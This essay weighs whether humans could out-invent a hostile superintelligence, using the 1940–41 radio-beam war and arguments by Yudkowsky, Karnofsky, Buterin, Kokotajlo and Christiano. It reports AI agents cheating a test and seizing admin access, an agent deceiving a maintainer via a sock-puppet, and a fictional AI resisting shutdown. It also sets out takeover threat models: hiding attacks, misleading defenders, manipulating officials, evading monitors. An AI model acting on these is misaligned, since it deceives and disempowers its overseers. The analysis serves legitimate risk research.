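# Could Humans Out-Invent a Smarter AI? Countermeasures in a Contest with a Superior Rival

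## The claim, the reply and how countermeasures work

Researchers of AI risk ask whether people could invent adequate defences if a highly capable AI turned against them. The hopeful answer is that people have always met new weapons with new defences, so presumably they could do it again against an AI. The standard reply is that the AI would be the better inventor and would produce new attacks faster than people could answer the old ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares side with the reply in *We'd Lose*, an online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call keeping up with such a system "a dicey affair". Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, rates the defenders' chances higher.

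The enemy in both arguments is a superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at almost every kind of thinking, including invention and planning. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest that the gap could be as wide as the one between people and fieldmice, though the dispute does not depend on a gap that wide. A counter-invention is a device, method or policy created to defeat a rival's new means of attack. For example, searchlights and blackout policies are both counter-inventions against night bombers.

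The difficulty of counter-invention depends partly on the offence-defence balance, which is how hard it is to attack successfully in a given field compared with how hard it is to prevent the attack. This balance differs between fields, so a better inventor may overwhelm its rivals in one field and cause them only minor trouble in another. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Rendall and colleagues discuss it mostly as something one state might gain over others, but they add that an AI outside human control could end up holding it. The result would be a takeover, in which AI systems control events and humans can no longer stop them. They also report that the political scientist James Fearon disagrees. He thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent in ways that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

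All of this assumes that a hostile AI exists. How likely one is to arise is a separate dispute, and someone who thinks the chance is tiny can still ask who would win.

### The countermeasure loop

To answer a new attack, defenders have to notice it, understand it, and then invent, build and deploy an answer. These five steps make up the countermeasure loop. The closing time is the time from the attack's first use until the defenders deploy a working answer.

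Simple arithmetic shows why speed matters so much to the reply. Suppose the attacker introduces a new attack every T days and the defenders need C days to close each one. If the defenders can work on many countermeasures at once, about C/T attacks are open on an average day. With two new attacks a year and sixty days to close each one, the defenders are exposed about a third of the time. With a new attack every six days, they face ten open attacks at any moment. If they can work on only one countermeasure at a time, the backlog grows without limit whenever T is smaller than C. The ratio leaves out how much damage each attack does, which may matter more than the number of open attacks.

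### The radio beams of 1940–41

The contest between German bombers and British scientists over radio navigation illustrates the loop well because people on both sides later described it in detail. In 1940 Britain's air defences could hurt bombers by day but were almost useless at night. Bombers struggled to find their targets in the dark, and German engineers solved this problem with radio.

Their first system, Knickebein, grew out of a landing aid that the Lorenz company had built for airliners. The historian Alfred Price describes it in the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 28* (2003). A transmitter sent Morse dots along one narrow beam and dashes along another, overlapping beam. Where the two overlapped, in a lane only 0.3 degrees wide, the pilot heard a steady note. He flew along that lane until he met a second beam that crossed it at the point for dropping the bombs. The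 bombers needed no new equipment because their ordinary landing receivers could pick up the signal.

British intelligence pieced this together from several clues. In April 1940, according to HistoryNet, a captured German airman was carrying a note that gave "Knickebein" a fixed bearing, which made sense for a beam but not for an ordinary beacon. R. V. Jones, the physicist who ran scientific intelligence for the Air Staff, recalled in a 1986 lecture that engineers at Farnborough had noticed that the landing receivers in crashed German bombers were far more sensitive than landing required (reprinted in the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 41*, 2008). Then on 5 June the RAF's listening service intercepted a message that mentioned Knickebein and the town of Kleve. According to NSA's *Beams from Germany*, nobody in the listening service understood the message, but Jones did because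 he was already looking for a beam.

Jones still had to persuade others, including Churchill's science adviser, who doubted that such beams could work. He made his case at a Cabinet meeting on 21 June, but that afternoon officials leaned towards cancelling the flights that would search for the beams. Jones said that if they did, he would tell the prime minister who had countermanded his orders. A flight went ahead the next day and found two beams.

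Once people knew what to jam, the remaining steps were quick. The first jammers were converted hospital diathermy sets, machines that warm tissue with radio waves. Churchill ordered a jamming organisation at top priority, and it was ready two months later, about when the large-scale bombing began in August. The closing time was also roughly two months, counting from the discovery of the beams.

The purpose-built jammer spread 500 watts in every direction, while the Germans concentrated the same power through an aerial 315 feet across. German crews told Price that they could usually hear the beams through the jamming. They still stopped following the beams over Britain, because the jamming proved that the British knew where the beams were, and the crews feared that night fighters would be waiting along them. (The RAF had tried that a few times and caught nobody.) The jammer therefore worked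 by frightening the crews, and a calmer opponent might have measured the jamming, found it too weak to matter and kept following the beams.

The second system, X-Gerät, was more accurate, and only one unit used it. One beam marked the approach, three more crossed it, and a clock that measured the aircraft's speed between crossings released the bombs automatically. A prisoner had mentioned the name in March 1940. In the autumn British intelligence learned that the unit was using the system over Britain, and by mid-November the first jammers were in service. One stood on the bombers' path to Coventry on the night of 14 November and had no effect. It probably transmitted on the right frequency, but with the 1,500-hertz tone used against Knickebein, and the German receivers filtered for 2,000. The raid killed more than 500 people. Intelligence officers found the mistake when they examined a captured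 receiver, and engineers corrected the jammers.

For decades the story ended with the corrected jammers blunting the later raids, and Price had written it that way himself. Then he went to a reunion of the German unit and could not find a radio operator who remembered any such jamming. The officer who had set up the beams explained that the designers had expected jamming, so the stations switched on decoy beams early and conspicuously, and usually turned on the real ones only a few minutes before the leading bombers arrived. Price found just four occasions of effective jamming in the unit's raid reports, the first in December 1940 and the last two in May 1941. He attributes the poor results of the later raids mainly to weather, dark nights, less flammable targets and too few aircraft to mark them.

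Jones's report of January 1941 showed that the countermeasures had so far been almost entirely ineffective, which angered the staff responsible for them so much that they got it withdrawn for a while. How long Britain took to counter X-Gerät therefore depends on how effective a jammer must be to count. Starting from the autumn of 1940, Britain had a jammer within a couple of months and one that occasionally worked soon after. By Jones's account, a clearly effective one came only in May 1942, when jamming at a pitch above human hearing cut the share of German bombs on target from about 50 per cent to 13. The British had foreseen the need for this jamming and prepared it, but failed to use it for the first fortnight of raids.

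Y-Gerät, the third system, used a single beam and a distance measurement. The aircraft sent a signal back to the ground station, which worked out the range from the delay. Jones had a head start because the Oslo report, an anonymous German leak of 1939, had described measuring distance by radio. Engineers used the BBC's idle television transmitter at Alexandra Palace to rebroadcast the aircraft's signal, which spoiled the measurement. An enthusiasts' site, Teletronic's *History of the BBC*, dates the first jamming to February 1941 and adds that the engineers began at low power, so that the Germans blamed their own equipment. Popular accounts put the closing time near zero, but after X-Gerät it seems wise to discount the defenders' own view of their success. The contest then faded because Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941 and sent most of the bombers east.

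### Why equals can keep pace

Almost everything the British understood about the beams began with something the Germans had lost or let slip, such as a receiver in a wreck, a prisoner's remark or a message in a cipher that Britain could read. But a captured receiver is useful only to someone who understands what it is, as Jones points out in a 1996 paper printed in *Air Intelligence*. He writes that the new weapons of that war were "readily comprehensible to simple minds such as my own", and that a person who knew the basic principles could work out a countermeasure from them. Even an ordinary hobbyist of the time could build a radio. Jones rated German science equal to British science and German engineering better, and credited Britain's lead in using radar to scientists and officers who worked together.

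The same understanding helped the Germans when they came under attack. In July 1943 British bombers over Hamburg began dropping strips of metal foil, which filled German radar screens with false aircraft. Jack Furner, a bomber navigator at the time, gives the figures in the 2003 journal. Losses had been about 5 per cent of the aircraft on each raid, and they fell to 1.5 per cent on the first night with foil. German operators then learned to tell real echoes from false ones by their speed, and the fighters took up looser tactics that relied less on radar. Over Peenemünde the next month the RAF lost 40 of about 600 aircraft, a higher loss rate than before the foil.

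The main lesson of the case is that rivals of similar ability can keep pace because each can understand what the other has built, though they don't always manage it. The RAF's listening service missed the signals of the German Freya radar from July 1940 until February 1941, when one of Jones's officers took a receiver to the south coast and found them. The service was good at intercepting messages, but radar signals carry none. Britain never discovered the German nerve gases during the war. Jones called that probably the greatest British failure over a new German weapon, and he blamed it on leaving the judgement to chemical-warfare experts instead of the regular intelligence organisation.

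### How a superior rival could break the loop

An attacker needs to break only one of the five steps. Some of the methods below are speculative. Humans succeeded with others against their equals in 1940 and 1941, and a better planner might use them more thoroughly.

1. Noticing. The attack could pass for an accident, a natural disease or a run of faulty equipment. The engineers at Alexandra Palace achieved this for a few nights with an old television transmitter.
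2. Understanding. An AI might leave no wreckage and no prisoners, and its messages might be unreadable. Worse, the attack might rest on science that people have not worked out. A captured X-Gerät receiver would have been no use to Isaac Newton.
3. Inventing. The attacker could foresee the likely answer and prepare for it, as the German designers did with their decoy beams. Or it could simply have the next attack ready first.
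4. Building. The attacker could go after factories, supplies and the networks that run them. This step burdens both sides, though. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who point out that brilliant ideas still have to get through procurement and production, and an AI with wonderful designs and no workshops is in the same position.
5. Deploying. Someone has to decide to use the answer. In June 1940 officials nearly called off the search for the beams without any help from the enemy, and a rival skilled at persuasion would have such doubts to work on.

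The attacker could also mislead the defenders about whether their countermeasure works. British intelligence believed for months that it had beaten X-Gerät, and defenders who think they have succeeded have little reason to try something else. Finally, the first attack could do so much damage that nobody is left to develop a countermeasure, in which case how quickly the defenders can respond hardly matters.

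However, the defenders do not need a perfect countermeasure every time. The British jammer was too weak to hide the Knickebein beams, but German crews gave up on the beams anyway.

### Three versions of the question

Much of the disagreement comes from picturing different defenders. In the first version, humans are alone, with the laboratories and ordinary computers they have now. The reply is strongest here because the AI is by definition the better inventor. The only open questions are how large an advantage that gives it and how soon it would affect the outcome.

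In the second version, humans have AI tools that are weaker than the attacker or limited to particular jobs, such as finding flaws in software or designing vaccines. These tools could greatly shorten some steps of the loop but barely shorten others. A program might design a vaccine in an afternoon, but people would still have to manufacture it and persuade a cabinet to act. The outcome depends on how large a gap remains in the field where the attack comes.

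In the third version, humans have AIs on their side that are as capable as the attacker. The attacker then no longer has an advantage in invention, and the contest looks more like 1940, with the result depending on who has more factories, who started first and whether the field favours attack or defence. But people would be relying on AI allies whose work they could not fully check. If those allies were hostile too, the defenders would be back in the first version with an additional enemy.

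## The case that the AI would stay ahead

People who give the standard reply tend to argue it in pieces. For humans facing a superintelligence alone, the pieces fit together like this:

1. Human ability is not a ceiling, so AI can become much better than the best humans at intellectual work.
2. Invention is intellectual work. A superintelligence would therefore be better than humans at inventing attacks.
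3. The AI keeps this lead in every round. It would be the better inventor of the tenth attack as well as the first, and it would be better at predicting how humans will answer each one.
4. Human counter-inventions would therefore arrive too late or fail.

The argument depends most on the third premise, that the better inventor wins every round. There is good evidence for the first premise, and the second follows almost directly from the meaning of "superintelligence". But someone who accepts both can still doubt the third, since even a brilliant attack may fail if the field favours defence or the attacker has too few factories.

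### How well the premises hold up

The evidence for the first premise comes mostly from games. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) points out that within a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of the game and surpassed every human player within three days. Humans were clearly nowhere near a ceiling in Go. This is weaker evidence about weapons, because a Go program can play millions of practice games under exactly the same rules as a real match, and nobody can practise with a new weapon that way.

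Mathematics is a closer comparison, since finding a proof is a kind of invention. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said that AI had brought more mathematical progress in October than the whole previous decade had. But unlike a proof, which a mathematician can check at a desk, a weapon has to work on actual machines or bodies.

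The second premise is safe mainly because of how people define superintelligence. Bensinger and colleagues even include economic, scientific and military capacities in the definition. An AI that substantially surpassed humans in military capacity would be expected to beat them in a war. The interesting question is whether a system that was only much better at thinking would acquire that military capacity too.

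The third premise depends on the difference between having a better weapon and being a better inventor. A better weapon can lose its advantage, as the German Knickebein system did when the British learned to jam it, but a better inventor still has the ability that produced the weapon and can make another. It can also prepare for the countermeasure in advance, as the designers of the decoy beams did.

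Suppose that in each round the attacker has a 10 per cent chance of doing damage from which the defenders cannot recover. The defenders then have about a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten rounds and about a 12 per cent chance of surviving twenty. If the rounds never stop and the attacker's chance never shrinks, the defenders eventually lose.

Suppose the defenders can also end the contest for good, perhaps by finding the AI and switching it off. If the attacker wins a given round with probability a, and the defenders end the contest in that round with probability d, the attacker wins overall with probability a/(a + d). If both are 10 per cent, each side is equally likely to win. The reply therefore holds only if d is much smaller than a, which is a further assumption about how well the AI can hide and protect itself.

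Yudkowsky and Soares, who also co-wrote *The Problem*, make their case in chapter 6 of their book. The chapter's online page at If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies lists the questions that the chapter itself takes up:

- How could an AI beat humanity in a fight?
- How could it threaten anyone while stuck inside a computer?
- Does the argument rely on impossible technology, given that even a superintelligence cannot break the laws of physics?
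- Would it take a long time to develop a decisive technological advantage?

Readers who raise these questions have usually granted that the AI would be the better inventor. They doubt that it could turn good ideas into force against people who control the buildings, the power supply and the armies. This is another reason to think the first two premises are the easy part of the argument.

### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

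Yudkowsky argues that we can predict the AI would win without knowing how. Someone who plays Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, can predict with great confidence that they will lose, even though they cannot reliably predict its moves. If they could, they could play those moves themselves and would be as good as the program.

The idea goes back to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, who argued that an author cannot work out what a much smarter character would do without being that smart too. Yudkowsky developed this by separating predictions about actions from predictions about outcomes. An observer might consider a dozen moves plausible for a chess engine's next turn, yet be 99 per cent sure of the game's result. As the engine improves, its moves become harder to predict and the result becomes easier to predict.

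Stockfish's unpredictability is different from randomness. A player who rolled dice to pick moves would be even harder to predict, and any sensible observer would bet against him. The observer bets on Stockfish because its moves are aimed at winning, it is the stronger player, and strength decides chess games that start from equal positions.

People dispute the last of these in the contest with a hostile AI. Engines have played a huge number of recorded games against humans, but no superintelligence has ever fought a war with us. Chess armies also start equal, while humans would begin with all the territory and nearly all the weapons. Even a very strong engine can lose to a much weaker player if it gives up enough pieces at the start.

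The chess comparison is a good answer to people who refuse to worry until someone describes the exact attack. But it is weak evidence that the AI would win, because superior skill may not decide a war as reliably as it decides a game of chess.

### Options that nobody can list

Vinge's point is about which option a stronger mind would choose. Yudkowsky makes a further claim about the options themselves, which he calls cognitive uncontainability. A stronger mind is uncontainable for a weaker one when the weaker mind cannot be sure that its list of the stronger mind's options includes the best one.

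Whether the AI would stay ahead depends on the domain. In noughts and crosses, a child can learn every line of play, and the most powerful computer can then at best draw against her. Chess is harder, because although people know all the legal moves, so an engine can't play one they have never heard of, they often fail to see what a move will lead to.

The real world is much richer than either because nobody has a list of the legal moves. What an attacker can do to a power grid or an immune system depends on facts that scientists have only partly discovered. An engineer who fortified a town in 1700 could have named many ways to breach its walls, but he would not have thought of bombing it from the air.

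Defenders often list the likely attacks and prepare for each one. That worked fairly well in 1940, when Jones knew enough about radio to suspect a beam before anyone had found one. Against an uncontainable attacker, the defenders' list would have gaps, and they wouldn't know where.

However, people can sometimes limit what an opponent can achieve without listing everything it might try. In chess, a lone king cannot give checkmate, however strong the engine playing it. Physics likewise prevents a superintelligence from sending signals faster than light or running a factory without energy. Uncontainability is therefore a reason to distrust lists of attacks, but it doesn't show that every defence would fail. Still, most of the limits people can be sure of are too loose to protect anyone, just as the conservation of energy is not much help against a virus.

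### Bostrom's superpowers

None of this tells the defenders what the AI would actually be good at. The philosopher Nick Bostrom offered a list in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He described six "cognitive superpowers", areas in which an AI might greatly exceed humans. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, summarises them on his blog, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*:

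- **Intelligence amplification:** the AI does its own research into better AI and gains other abilities that way.
- **Strategy:** it makes better plans than people could imagine, and it avoids any takeover attempt that they might detect and stop.
- **Social manipulation:** it exploits human psychology.
- **Hacking:** it breaks into software across the world.
- **Technology research:** it develops weapons that are quick and cheap to build but powerful enough to defeat armies.
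- **Economic productivity:** it quickly generates great wealth for itself or its human allies.

The abilities that matter most in a contest of inventions are technology research, which supplies the attacks, and strategy, which governs when to use them and how to respond to countermeasures. Bostrom lists overcoming intelligent opposition among the uses of strategy. Each ability is much less dangerous without the other. A brilliant weapons designer with no sense of strategy might reveal each weapon as soon as it worked, giving people time to study it, while a brilliant strategist with no new weapons would have to win by means that people already understand.

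If capable AIs attempt only the attacks they expect to succeed, the attacks that people defeat will mostly come from weak or careless systems. A long run of victories would therefore be poor evidence that people would defeat the next attack. However, a capable AI could misjudge its chances, since it would have had no practice at overthrowing anyone.

Intelligence amplification could widen the gap between the AI and humans during the contest, so defenders who measured the AI's abilities at the start might soon be relying on outdated information. How quickly that could happen depends on the speed of research.

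### Winning by numbers

Karnofsky does not think the danger depends on superpowers. He imagines AIs that can each do roughly what a person working remotely from a computer can do, assumes they coordinate against humanity, and asks how many there would be.

His answer is that, because training an AI system takes far more computation than running it, whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computing power to run a great many copies. The number of copies that could run for a year is the computation used in training divided by the computation one copy needs for a year.

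If training takes 10³⁰ operations and a copy needs 10¹⁴ operations per second, the computing power used for training could run about 320 million copies for a year. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so each copy needs about 3.15 × 10²¹ operations, and 10³⁰ divided by that is about 320 million.

Using a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky estimated that several hundred million copies of the AI could run for about a year each. That is more than 1,000 times the workforce of Google or Intel, more than 100 times the US armed forces (including reserves), and roughly 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. He treats this as a starting point, because the AIs could earn money to rent more hardware and could find ways to run more copies on each machine.

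Several of the inputs look different now than when Karnofsky wrote in 2022. He assumed that human-level AI would arrive around 2036 and noted that a later date would make the numbers larger, so an earlier date should make them smaller. If training took a thousandth of the computation in the example above and running each copy took the same amount as in that example, there would be about 320,000 copies, roughly the staff of one very large company. Leading systems since 2024 have also worked through hard problems at length before answering, so each copy needs more computation to do the same job.

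But Karnofsky counted only the computing power used for training, and companies can run a finished model on much more than that. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, describes systems running on three large cloud services, across a substantial fraction of the world's AI chips. These changes move the estimate in opposite directions, so the figure of several hundred million is too uncertain to rely on heavily. If the starting population is smaller, the argument depends more on how fast the AIs could multiply and whether people would react in the meantime.

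A large number of human-level AIs would also strain the countermeasure loop, but at a different point than a superior intelligence would. They would mostly invent things that a clever human could have invented, so defenders who captured a device would have a fair chance of understanding it. The defenders' problem would be the number of attacks. If a new attack came every day and each took sixty days to counter, sixty would be uncountered at any moment.

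Karnofsky's argument depends heavily on his assumption that the AIs coordinate. One objection is that AIs belonging to different companies and governments would keep each other in check. He replies that what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans. That is right if the AIs are all on the same side, but if half of them were reliably helping people, the advantage in numbers would largely disappear.

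### Christiano's Hinton Lectures

Judging by progress since 2018, Christiano said, the world could in four years have billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything and think far faster. He was speaking for himself in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on 9–11 November, after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. He co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI on people's ratings of its answers.

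In the published text of his lectures, Christiano compares anyone who tried to stop the AIs after a takeover, including the US president, to a private citizen trying to stop the US military. In the second lecture, on how AIs could take over, he sees advantages for them in hacking, politics and persuasion, robots and drones, and new weapons.

His case is most concrete on hacking. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents cheated in a cybersecurity test, attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and gained administrator access to the OpenAI system that was running the test. Rob Wiblin, who introduces the published lectures, writes that the incident followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, except mainly that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.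 The incident is good evidence that AI can already get past defences that people have built, but much weaker evidence that it could keep doing so after people had studied the attack.

On persuasion, Christiano said that an AI could "recruit human allies or … play off humans with conflicting goals" (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If a government took drastic action to shut an AI down, the AI could sow confusion, and people might not know whether the AI was to blame or whether the government or a technology company was abusing it. This would hinder deployment, the last step of the loop.

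Christiano also gave an example of an AI trying to deceive someone. During an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), the agent then created a second agent that posed as a user of the product and told the human maintainer that the request was reasonable. This is an old trick that human fraudsters often use. The incident shows that AI systems will sometimes deceive people to get a task done, but it doesn't show that they are unusually good at deception.

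One way an AI could act outside a computer is through robots and drones. Christiano warned that powerful AI could commandeer robots and other physical infrastructure. How much it would gain depends on how many machines people had built and connected by then. Karnofsky expects that number to be large, because companies profit from using AI throughout the economy.

Of the four advantages, only new weapons clearly require the AI to out-invent people. It could achieve a lot with ordinary software flaws, ordinary lies and robots that humans had built. Christiano's case therefore depends less on a race of inventions than the four-step argument does. El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) reports that he described a snowball effect in which an AI gains control of one company, spreads across the internet, absorbs other companies and recruits human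 allies until it has pushed humanity aside. In the model above, each success would raise the attacker's chance of winning the next round and lower the defenders' chance of ending the contest.

Mowshowitz suspects that many people do not believe an incident of this kind could snowball, and he calls this a key point of disagreement. He accepts that it could, but he lists several ways it might stop. For example, the AI might take its reward and want nothing further, or people might notice the problem while they could still reverse it. Only the second is about who would win a contest, because in the first the AI never really starts one.

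Christiano has given several probabilities, which are easy to confuse because they have different conditions. The September figures come from *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), and the 16 November figures come from an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 September | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | 4% within one year, 15% within three |
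| 9 November | Takeover, if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can | Something like a coin flip |
| 10 November | Sustained acceleration of AI progress | About two-thirds, up from 50% two months earlier |
| 16 November | Takeover within a year | Closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly more than 10% at full speed |
| 16 November | Superintelligence within a year, without a slowdown | About one-third |

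Christiano says such numbers express subjective opinion and don't come from a quantitative model. Infobae adds that he based the two-thirds on data in which he has low confidence. El Diario de Sonora leaves out the condition on the coin flip, which also matters. Christiano hopes the real probability is much lower, because he doesn't expect developers to take the fastest possible path, but he still calls the risk exceptionally high.

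Each takeover figure combines the chance that sufficiently powerful AI exists, the chance that it turns against people and the chance that it then succeeds, so none of them is an estimate of who would win a contest.

Christiano's November figures allow a rough estimate of the AI's chance of winning. He puts the chance of a takeover within a year at significantly more than 10 per cent if AI development continues at full speed, and the chance of superintelligence at about a third if there is no slowdown. If those conditions are roughly the same and a takeover requires superintelligence, dividing the first figure by the second puts the chance of a takeover given superintelligence above 30 per cent. That includes cases where the AI never tries, so the implied chance that it would win if it tried must be at least as high and is probably higher.

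According to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, Christiano also said before the lectures that there was a real chance that, within six to eighteen months, humanity would face AI systems that would be very hard to defeat in an open fight. In his September statement, he wrote that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, meaning more reliable ways to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend. His view of who would win is therefore much closer to that of Yudkowsky and Soares than his 15 per cent figure suggests.

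## The case that humans could hold their own

People who think humans could survive a contest with a hostile AI give two different reasons. Buterin accepts that intelligence brings enormous power, and argues that the defenders would gain a lot of it too. Other writers doubt that intelligence brings so much power. They include the essayist Maciej Ceglowski, the researcher Katja Grace, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The two reasons don't combine very well, because if intelligence matters little in a war, intelligent AI allies won't help the defenders much either.

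### How *AI 2027* ends

Buterin made his case in reply to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a story that describes month by month how superhuman AI might arrive and has two endings. In the darker one, a fictional American company called OpenBrain finds evidence in autumn 2027 that its best system, Agent-4, is working against it. A committee of company and government representatives votes six to four to keep using Agent-4, because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, whose single goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. OpenBrain uses three older AIs to monitor Agent-5, but two are obsolete and the third is Agent-4.

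In the scenario AI 2027, Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup by December 2027, but people could probably still shut it down, so it makes itself useful instead. Officials with access talk to it for hours every day. Kokotajlo and his co-authors say their plot would work even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

Agent-5 later makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, which is also misaligned. They create a joint successor, Consensus-1, which both governments accept as a way to keep the peace. In 2030 Consensus-1 spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. Then it releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities, waits until almost everyone carries them, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

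There is hardly any contest of inventions in this ending. Nobody works on a countermeasure because hardly anybody knows there is an enemy.

### Buterin's charge

Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, objects that in the scenario the leading AI acquires godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays roughly where it was. He thinks this contradicts the rest of the story, in which medicine has cured cancer and ageing by 2029 and nanobots are an emerging technology by 2030. If the strongest AI can turn fields into factories by then, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters. Buterin admits that many of his defences would be unrealistic on a short timetable in today's world, but construction in the scenario is much faster, and defenders should benefit from that too.

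He would counter engineered diseases with a combination of cleaner air, rapid testing and stronger immunity. He expects defenders to end up with the advantage in computer security, because developers with good AI bug-finders could remove flaws before releasing their software. He argues that if the 100 million superintelligent copies in *AI 2027*, thinking at 2,400 times human speed, couldn't produce code free of fatal flaws, superintelligence would be much weaker than the story depicts.

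That is a good reply to someone who thinks secure software is impossible, but a weaker one to someone who thinks the AI would know how to write it and keep it for itself.

To protect people from a superhumanly persuasive AI, Buterin proposes giving each of them a slightly weaker AI that runs on their own device, acts in their interest, and points out tricks and threats. A Taiwanese app already checks messages for scams on the user's phone. Equipping everyone would take too long on the timetable of *AI 2027*, so Buterin would settle for equipping the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the important decisions. He would also like people to get their information from many separate sources, so that no single system could mislead everyone at once.

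All of this depends on three conditions, which Buterin lists himself:

- Local authorities run physical security, and the hostile AI doesn't control all of them.
- The AI can't immediately hack everyone else's defences and switch them off.
- The AI doesn't dominate public information so thoroughly that nobody wants to build defences.

He thinks the local-authority condition could hold or fail, since governments might all come to depend on one contractor or might choose a mixture of local and open-source systems. If the three conditions were independent and each had a 70 per cent chance of holding, the chance of all three holding would be about 34 per cent. They probably aren't independent, since an AI that controlled public information would also find it easier to capture police forces.

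In *AI 2027*, the AI wins over most senior officials years before it attacks anyone. Buterin's disagreement with the story is therefore more about politics than about air filters. Someone could accept everything he says about filters and still expect Agent-5 to talk the government out of buying them.

### An attack that might partly fail

Buterin argues that humans need only make an attack likely to fail at least in part, because an AI that already held a powerful position might then decide not to try. He doesn't predict a clean victory for humans, and he thinks a full biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous whatever people did.

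Suppose the AI gets V if it leaves people alone, W if a takeover succeeds and F if one fails. It gains from attacking only if its chance of success is greater than

(V − F) / (W − F).

Partial defences deter an AI that benefits from peace much better than one that is about to be shut down. If a complete victory is worth 100 to the AI, a failure is worth nothing and peace is worth 90, it gains from attacking only if its chance of winning is above 90 per cent. Defences that cut that chance from 99 per cent to 80 would be enough to prevent the attack. But if people are about to shut the AI down, peace might be worth only 5, and it would gain from attacking even with a 6 per cent chance of winning.

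The deterrent also requires that a failed attack would leave the AI worse off. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, doubts this. He agrees that Buterin's measures could prevent a single knockout blow, but not that they would stop Consensus-1 from winning the war that followed. Even if France had a power grid that no superintelligence could hack, it would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones from American and Chinese factories. If the AI can still win slowly after its first attack fails, F is nearly as large as W and little deters it.

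Kokotajlo also concedes that real events would probably be much messier than the ending he helped write, which he and his co-authors kept simple partly to save words.

### How far behind the defenders could be

Kokotajlo doesn't accept that everyone else stands still in his story. He imagines, though the story never says so, that the leading AI companies spend 2028 absorbing, partnering with or crushing their competitors. By 2029 nearly all new technology comes from two centres whose AIs are working towards the same misaligned ends, so even the world's second-strongest AI isn't on humanity's side.

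Even a friendly rival might be too far behind. Kokotajlo thinks a six-month lead would probably be too large to overcome, and would be more optimistic if several companies stayed within three months of the leader. Tom Davidson, who also researches rapid AI progress, replied that defenders six months behind should be fine because building physical infrastructure takes years.

The value of a lead depends on how AI grows. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Buterin described three cases. If every AI grows exponentially, the ratio between the leader and the others stays the same. If growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. If progress comes in one sudden leap, whoever makes it first may also make all the later improvements first, and then take over.

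Estimates of the attacker's lead can differ widely because they depend on how fast capability doubles. If it doubles every d months and the defenders are L months behind, the attacker is 2^(L/d) times as capable. With a doubling every six months, a six-month lag makes the attacker twice as capable. With a doubling every month, the same lag makes it 64 times as capable, and a three-month lag makes it eight times as capable. However, these factors describe thinking ability, and Davidson's point is about physical construction. If both sides have to wait two years for their factories, the attacker's lead in thinking may be largely wasted.

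*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026), a later story from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, keeps the timetable of *AI 2027* but cuts OpenBrain's lead over two American rivals to one month and has Agent-4 resist being shut down. Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal it, joins forces with China's leading AI and spreads to more than a dozen countries, some of which put it in charge of their drones and missiles. Even then, the two AIs estimate their chance of a takeover at only 10 per cent, and they expect the Americans to pull ahead of them soon. So they bargain with Elara-3, an American AI on the humans' side. Under the deal, Elara-3 and its human allies get the Earth and a quarter of the rest of the universe.

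By the formula above, a 10 per cent chance of everything was worth much less to the two AIs than a guaranteed three-quarters of space. A story can't prove anything, because its author decides what happens. This author also assumed that alignment would be slightly easier than in *AI 2027*, and Kokotajlo found the result a bit too fast and too optimistic. Still, the people best known for the takeover ending reached a different one when they narrowed the lead and gave humanity a reliable ally.

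It also fits Buterin's view. He writes that defence is unrealistic precisely when one actor gets far ahead and nobody else keeps up even roughly. Kokotajlo would agree with that, but the two differ on how likely such a world is and whether people can do much to avoid it.

### Whether people would bother

Yudkowsky objects that people often don't build the defences that are possible. Commenting in Kokotajlo's thread before reading Buterin's essay, he asked where he could find the AI that talks people out of delusions brought on by chatbots, and why nobody had built it in advance. He added that even after Covid-19, governments did not shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous.

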